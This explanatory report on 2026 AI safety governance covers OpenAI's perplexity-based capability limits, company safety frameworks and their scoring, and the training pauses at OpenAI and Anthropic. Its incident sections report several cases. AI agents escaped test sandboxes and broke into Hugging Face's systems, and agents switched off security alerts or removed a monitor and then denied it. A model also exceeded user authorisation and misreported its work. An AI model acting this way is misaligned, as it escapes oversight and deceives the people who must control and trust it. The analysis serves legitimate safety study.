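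The first principle is new for OpenAI. Under its Preparedness Framework, better safeguards can in principle make any model acceptable. OpenAI now argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This is a sensible place to begin, since people who can't tell what a model is doing also can't trust most other evidence that it is safe.

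OpenAI adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. This implies that it would stop if there were no other way to build it, but OpenAI does not say what evidence would show that. It also accepts that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, but does not name anyone to make those judgements.

### Measuring intelligence by prediction

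OpenAI's proposal builds on *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. Pachocki argues that developers should compare their models by their perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text.

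To calculate perplexity, testers show the model a text that was not in its training data. At each token they record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

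OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. In the example, the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its scores correspond to the typical probabilities below (more exactly, geometric means).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities that Pachocki connects with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
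| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| The first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but "further transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki worries most that AI will soon improve pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a new model suddenly began to solve one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

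He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers can check perplexity during training, before anyone has discovered what the model can do. A limit on perplexity would also apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done, which avoids the argument over what share of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI.

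But Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Choosing a limit would be hard because nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score. The proposal also gives no human score on the same scale, so perplexity alone could show that one model is ahead of another but not how far either is ahead of people.

### Problems with perplexity

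Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the perplexity score. If a second model also gave the passage a total probability of 1/256 but divided it into two tokens instead of four, its perplexity would be the square root of 256, which is 16, instead of 4. Mint's *Explained* says more generally that perplexity can compare models only on the same data with the same method of dividing it.

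A known solution to this problem is to report bits per byte, which is the total uncertainty in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests this in a statement thezvi quotes. If the passage is 16 bytes long, both models score 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5 bits per byte. Companies can also compare scores directly, as Microsoft did when it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokenizer. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

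Differences in training data are harder to remove. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. A model trained on more code of the same kind would score better without being more generally intelligent. Under a cap, a company might even want a bad score. Larkfield could leave code out of pretraining to stay within the limit, then teach the model to program.

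The most serious problem is that perplexity does not measure the capabilities models gain after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. On OpenAI's graph, thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. A cap just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years. This is a strong reason to use perplexity only together with other tests, as OpenAI now proposes.

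The scale also has a floor at an unknown level, because part of any text is impossible to predict. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in the score will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence. The thresholds would then have to get closer together, because evenly spaced ones would permit larger and larger jumps.

Finally, the public can't check the figures. OpenAI can't publish its internal code, and a published test would soon end up in other companies' training data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits it has little test data. Embedded evaluators could check the scores if companies let them.

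Even so, several critics of the measure welcomed its publication. thezvi argues that scores need not be comparable between companies at first, because the change between a company's successive models matters more. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to the usual alternative of measuring computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using it more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, wants other companies to publish their scores.

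The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposed limits. Suleyman supported sharing scores but did not commit Microsoft to a cap. Anthropic had not agreed to the limits either, and may not have been free to. According to thezvi, securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December, after its stock-market listing.

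### Too weak, or too convenient?

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The bill is stricter than the 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift the ban if its two conditions were met. A ban would settle how long each generation should wait, but legislators would need a measure of capability at least as much as OpenAI does, because they would have to define the AI they were banning.

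Others suspect that the companies want rules that suit them. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who argues that rules only large companies can afford would let those companies keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about the officials who could switch it off. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own pace, and notes that Anthropic, which wants to slow the race, is currently winning it.

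The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against the November proposals than it might have been. Amodei rejects both a single federal rule that overrides state laws and immunity for companies that comply, which a company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably want. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and InfoCom reports that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also burden the leading company most. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because the power to extend a wait makes the rule flexible but could also be used for political ends.

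There is better reason to doubt how firm Anthropic's commitment is. According to thezvi, the company told investors before its listing that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers may have insisted on this sentence to protect the company from shareholders' claims. Even so, it means readers should not have taken the September essay as a promise about Anthropic's own plans.

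Another objection is that a slowdown would help rivals, above all China. President Trump has used that argument against strict rules, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected the September plan, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media attacked the same plan for the opposite reason, with the Global Times calling it an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each side was reacting to a different part of the plan, because Amodei wants both to slow American companies and to restrict China's access to the means of catching up.

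Those restrictions are Amodei's reply to Trump. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and protect model weights and research secrets from theft. He would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. A larger lead over China would give American companies time to be careful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while they wait for a law.

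However, Amodei puts the lead of American companies over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too. His proposal therefore depends on effective export controls or an agreement with China. thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates and considers the objection manageable.

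The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie is more doubtful. He told Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, that people who think they can control the speed of such things are "deluding themselves". That may be true of research in general, but a new frontier model needs a great deal of computing power, which only a few companies have, so there are far fewer places to watch than Diffie's remark suggests.

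### What Google, Meta and xAI have said

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei in September, saying that the details needed work but that the direction was "correct for meeting this critical moment". Google has since kept releasing frontier models and has not proposed a limit of its own. PYMNTS reports that some Google researchers have questioned OpenAI's measure because a low perplexity does not prove that a model's answers are accurate. This is true, but it is a weak objection to Pachocki's proposal, because he wants to use perplexity to measure progress in general ability, not to judge individual answers.

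Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but would not limit recursive self-improvement, which needs no public release.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was not among the chief executives who endorsed the September plan, and Meta's clearest written position is still its safety framework. Meta could accept OpenAI's second principle without changing much, because it already promises to apply safeguards before going further, but a waiting period or a cap on capability would be a new commitment.

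## Have companies kept their written commitments?

Companies have kept some of their written commitments and clearly broken a few. Many others leave so much to the company's judgement that outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept them. Companies have also rewritten several demanding commitments before those commitments could constrain them. Breaking a promise, rewriting it and wording it too vaguely to be broken are separate failures that need different remedies, though critics tend to call all three breaking promises.

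### Are the promises precise enough to check?

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has examined the wording in most detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR compared in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted dimensions.

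| Dimension | What the researchers looked for | Median score | Score for combining the best existing texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways of finding known and unknown risks, and of working out how each could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds for abilities and safeguards | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specific safeguards, evidence that they work, and continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
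| Risk governance | Named decision-makers, independent challenge, audits and openness | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, and it scored less for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach, so the scores are not comparable to exam marks.

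Companies scored best on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve earning at least half marks. They scored worst on commitments that require a number. None scored above 10% for stating how well its safeguards must work, for example by capping the share of attacks that may succeed. None expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, and nine companies scored zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

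Suppose Larkfield promises that attacks on its safeguards will succeed less than 1% of the time. A tester who succeeds in 30 of 1,000 attempts has shown that Larkfield broke its promise. If Larkfield had promised only "robust" safeguards, it could respond to the same result by saying that "robust" meant something weaker.

The last column of the table shows how a company could raise its score to 54%, three times the median, by copying the best text that any of the twelve had published on each criterion. Examples include G42's risk committee and annual outside audits, Anthropic's fixed schedule for repeating tests, OpenAI's board committee with power to reverse decisions, and Nvidia's safety drills.

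The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance methods that banks and airlines already use, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. Companies, including Microsoft, usually argue that the science is too young for strict numerical thresholds. That may justify leaving out a number, but it doesn't explain why most of the twelve companies had no independent audit or senior risk officer, since neither requires new science.

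Like METR's count, the study records whether a promise exists but shows little about how strong it is. It also can't show what companies do in private, where some may be more careful than their documents suggest. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Several of the texts are now out of date, including the version of Anthropic's policy that still had the general promise to pause.

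### How an outside panel graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they write. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June. Each gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results.

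| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Future of Life Institute: overall grade | Future of Life Institute: safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- (0.87) | D- |
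| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F (0.33) | F |

Much like SaferAI, the panel complained that companies rarely state what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards, so the public can't tell when they should have acted. The panel also found that almost no company obtains an independent review of its safety tests. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", which is too late to protect against a model that misbehaves inside the company.

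The panel's most specific criticisms were about who makes decisions. It objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group and that Google DeepMind and xAI do not name their decision-makers. It also found that Meta had given its board no stated power over deployment. The institute's recommendations include abolishing OpenAI's override and appointing a risk officer at Google.

The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met, so it is not a neutral examiner. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that call, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. These two indicators favor companies that agree or cooperate with the institute, but they can't account for much of the gap between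 a C+ and an F.

The two assessments also do not fully confirm each other, because the institute took its criteria for safety frameworks and some of the evidence from SaferAI, although the institute's panel did the grading. The grades describe the companies as they were in early June, before xAI replaced its framework and OpenAI extended its monitoring.

### Deadlines and reports that companies missed

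Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. This was the one promise in the commitments that anybody could check. SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve of the twenty signatories. Stelling and colleagues list six others that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, are in neither group.

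So at least six of the twenty companies broke a clear promise to publish a framework by the deadline. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The companies had chosen this obligation themselves and could have met it with a few pages, so no interpretation of the text could excuse their failure.

xAI's case is less simple. It published a draft on the first day of the summit, saying that it would finish the document within three months. The final version appeared in August 2025, about six months after the draft. Meanwhile, in July, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow through, since xAI had committed to sharing its test results.

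Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, published a short model card on 16 April and added more detail on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had described the first release as experimental, and it said it was honouring its commitments.

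Google did not clearly break the Seoul commitments by publishing its report three weeks after release, because the signatories promised to report publicly but set no deadline for any particular model. But the delay went against the report's purpose, which is to help people judge a model's risks while they decide whether and how to use it. The release was public even though Google called it experimental, so people were already using the model without the report. A promise to publish the report by the day of release would have prevented the dispute.

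### Rules that companies rewrote before they applied

xAI's draft of February 2025 had included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework came out a month later without them, as Stelling and colleagues point out. xAI had not broken a rule, because the thresholds were never more than a draft. But a reader of the final version would not know that xAI had once thought such results worth a warning, or that it already had a model that produced them.

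The same researchers compared the two texts line by line and found that xAI had often replaced "would" with "may" in its commitments. xAI had promised to let outside teams test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it might show such teams unredacted copies of its publications.

Google DeepMind made comparable changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of "substantially accelerating" AI progress, while version 3.0 compares progress only with "historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw the framework with "appropriate governance function". Removing the figure matters more now than it did then, because METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was close to a doubling, and any similar estimate for Google could have been compared with the old figure.

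A company can have good reasons to rewrite its framework. It may learn that a threshold was badly designed, and a framework that nobody could change would soon be useless. But outsiders can't tell an improvement from a retreat if the company gives no reasons. Stelling and colleagues recommend a log that explains each change, and they cite Anthropic as an example of openness because it published a long justification when it dropped its pause pledge. The Future of Life Institute's panel was much harsher about the same decision. One reviewer judged that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

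Both views can be right, because explaining a retreat makes it honest but doesn't make the old promise more reliable. It would help more if a company promised to apply any weaker rule only to models it starts training after the change. The company could still correct its mistakes, but it could not remove a threshold because a finished model had just crossed it. Under such a promise, Anthropic could not have relaxed its security standard eight days before the standard first applied to one of its models.

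### Promises too vague to break

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. They promised to test their models by having people try to make them misbehave, share information about risks, secure model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated content, report publicly, research risks to society, and use AI to address society's greatest challenges.

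*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether companies had kept the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the original text. The evidence was what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

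Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. The three indicators were good cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Together, the 16 companies earned about eight of 48 possible points. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and they may have good reason to keep those details from thieves. Some of the eleven mostly do not develop models and had few weights of their own to protect. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how secure the weights were. It is better evidence that the White House had accepted a promise without any way to check whether companies kept it.

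The scope of the commitments was also a problem. For the first seven companies to sign, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built such a model could comply by doing nothing. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Wang and colleagues propose that future commitments state the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. These requirements would have improved OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, because nobody had settled how to count the fifth. Requiring evidence would show when a company had broken a commitment, though it would not force the company to keep it.

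### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level. But the model had passed the alarm threshold on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that it was High and applied safeguards as a precaution.

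At this level the framework requires safeguards against misuse and, before large-scale internal use, against misalignment. OpenAI had put considerable work into preventing misuse, with automated monitors, identity checks for some users and more than 3,500 hours of attacks by outside testers.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards against misalignment. The group argued that OpenAI had classified the model as High, and that its own framework required the safeguards for that level to be ready. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

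OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of models like GPT-5.3-Codex for five months, but the monitors reviewed activity afterwards and could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report described in its framework, but argued that it didn't need one. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

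The safety reasoning is sensible. A model that can break into computers but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to steal its own weights or quietly sabotage months of research. Few people would have objected if OpenAI had written the condition into its framework in 2025.

But it had not, and there are good reasons to prefer the critics' reading. The framework's requirement for High cyber models does not mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the relevant documents, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The framework also lists a model's inability to act alone as one argument OpenAI can make in its safeguards report, so a lack of autonomy was one way to meet the requirement. OpenAI instead used it to argue that the requirement did not apply, and so avoided making the full argument.

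OpenAI was also much less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it accepted the absence of clear evidence of the ability as enough, although it admitted that it had no robust tests for it and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its experts and the Safety Advisory Group. The same document reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still making meaningful progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. This makes it harder to accept a confident denial that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI was worried about, though it doesn't prove that the model had it.

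Reading the rule could not settle the dispute, because OpenAI had written it, interpreted it and judged whether the model met its conditions. OpenAI published its interpretation on the same day as the test results, so nobody could have known beforehand that the rule had an exception. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because California's law requires so little. A company may choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. The company told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

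Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "Evading the rules". That is probably fair, though the case has elements of all three failures. OpenAI broke the promise as literally worded. If the company's private intention decides what the words mean, the promise was too vague for anyone else to hold it to. The note about ambiguity amounted to a rewrite, though it came after the model had already triggered the rule.

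OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a later version of the framework, but version 2 still appears to be current. The same safeguard came up again in July, after the Hugging Face incident, when safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might have crossed its own red lines. By then OpenAI had known about the unclear wording for more than five months.

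## Did safety concerns slow development in 2026?

Safety concerns slowed parts of AI development in 2026, mostly by a few weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training twice, restricted one model and shelved another. Anthropic paused some training environments and postponed work on its next model until January 2027. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the only case in which a written threshold clearly played a part. Incidents and executives' own judgement led to most of the other decisions.

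### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

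In late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how serious the problem was. They made repairs and the tests resumed. OpenAI later found that the monitors it has since introduced would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

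The danger in this case came from tests that OpenAI ran as part of its safety work, with reduced safeguards, to learn what the models could do and which protections they needed.

### Had OpenAI already passed its own limit?

Nolan (2026) reported that several safety experts thought OpenAI's rogue models had reached the Critical level of its safety framework, at which the company had promised to halt development. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "looks awfully like" the research model met the criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework supported this.

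The answer depends on which of the two tests for Critical one applies. Johnston conceded that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough for the first, which requires attacks "of all severity levels". The experts have a stronger case on the second, which concerns new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, because the agents combined several unknown flaws over multiple days and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target, or that many agents had pooled their work while the threshold describes a single model, and the threshold is not worded precisely enough to resolve either point.

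OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, and in September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. So it evidently does not think the research model reached Critical, but it did not explain why in any of these posts. It did quarantine the research model's weights, so a Critical rating might have changed little for that model.

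### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's handling of Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra, is the best evidence that a written threshold changed what a company did. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown.

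The framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which is stricter than what the company did. OpenAI announced its new controls on the same day as its finding and let work that met them continue, so development never stopped completely. By 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems, and safety and alignment work had priority.

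OpenAI formally designated the model Critical only on 1 September, in a post that also judged its safeguards sufficient for release. On the most literal reading, the duty to halt began and ended that day. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on the earlier, uncertain result instead of waiting for proof. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

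OpenAI released Astra in September with limits on its hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of partners would get access to the most advanced abilities at first. OpenAI reported that Astra, as offered to other users, refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in 12 for other filters to catch. In a simulation based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Astra may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

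The restriction probably cost OpenAI money, since Fortune reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. But the loss may have been small, because starting with a small group of vetted customers is a normal way to sell a security product. OpenAI also warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### OpenAI's first training pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and the findings about Astra. It gave no exact dates, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the pause in July. If that is right, the pause began before OpenAI had its evidence on Astra, and the Hugging Face incident alone prompted it.

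Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI continued much of its other work during the slowdown. Its *Pacing our model development* stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research but published no figure for either.

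No capability threshold required the two-week pause. In another post, OpenAI presented it as an example of its general commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly wrote in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. A commitment this general can justify a pause, but it leaves the company's leaders to decide when to pause and for how long.

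### The September pause

The second pause had a more definite trigger. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and decided never to resume training that model. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's own account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, ties the pause to the events of 20 September. Condon's report instead linked it to OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites.

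OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. In fact, the model could reach the internet. The monitors did raise an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Because OpenAI had written down why it believed the training was safe, it could see that the argument no longer worked. That document came from OpenAI's newer practices, not from the Preparedness Framework.

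OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after what it counts as an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counts from the incident, but it announced the wider pause only on 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted about six days.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed them. It now trains its frontier models without internet access. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, the models practise browsing on a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI must simulate an attack before every frontier training run. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will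 last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI did not describe those safeguards.

OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, and it decided for itself when it had reached that point. Findings published later cast some doubt on its judgment. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this.

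Clubic also describes two incidents from early October, within days of the restart, in which agents doing ordinary programming work weakened OpenAI's monitoring. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed a monitor and then denied it. The incidents show that cutting off internet access left part of the problem unsolved, but not that OpenAI restarted too soon, because neither agent was in training at the time. OpenAI expects to pause again.

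### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. In two evaluations, the model was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users had authorised and less accurate in reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

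By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The article also reports that OpenAI treats the decision as separate from the September pause. OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, so it mainly lost time and the later stages of training.

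The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for dishonesty. OpenAI's provision for models that undermine their safeguards could have supported the decision, but Jain spoke of a trade-off and a high bar for models released to users. A model could miss that bar while staying below every threshold in the framework. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that the framework works, though a more impressive sign of what OpenAI's staff are willing to do.

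### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August the company reported that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its Risk Report had not called for these steps. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had concluded mid-month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the 186-page report. In October Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own rule for training, according to Clubic.

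The longest delay was at Anthropic, which moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards were still not good enough. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times, which reported no end date for either step.

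Amodei wrote that no safety incident caused the pretraining delay. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company had a lot of overdue work and needed to take people off other projects to do it.

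Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require the delay. Although the company had declared that it had met its automated research threshold, any duty to wait also depended on its rivals. The policy may still have influenced how Anthropic used the time, since the reassigned staff did roughly the security and monitoring work that the threshold calls for. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary actions first steps towards the legislation he proposes.

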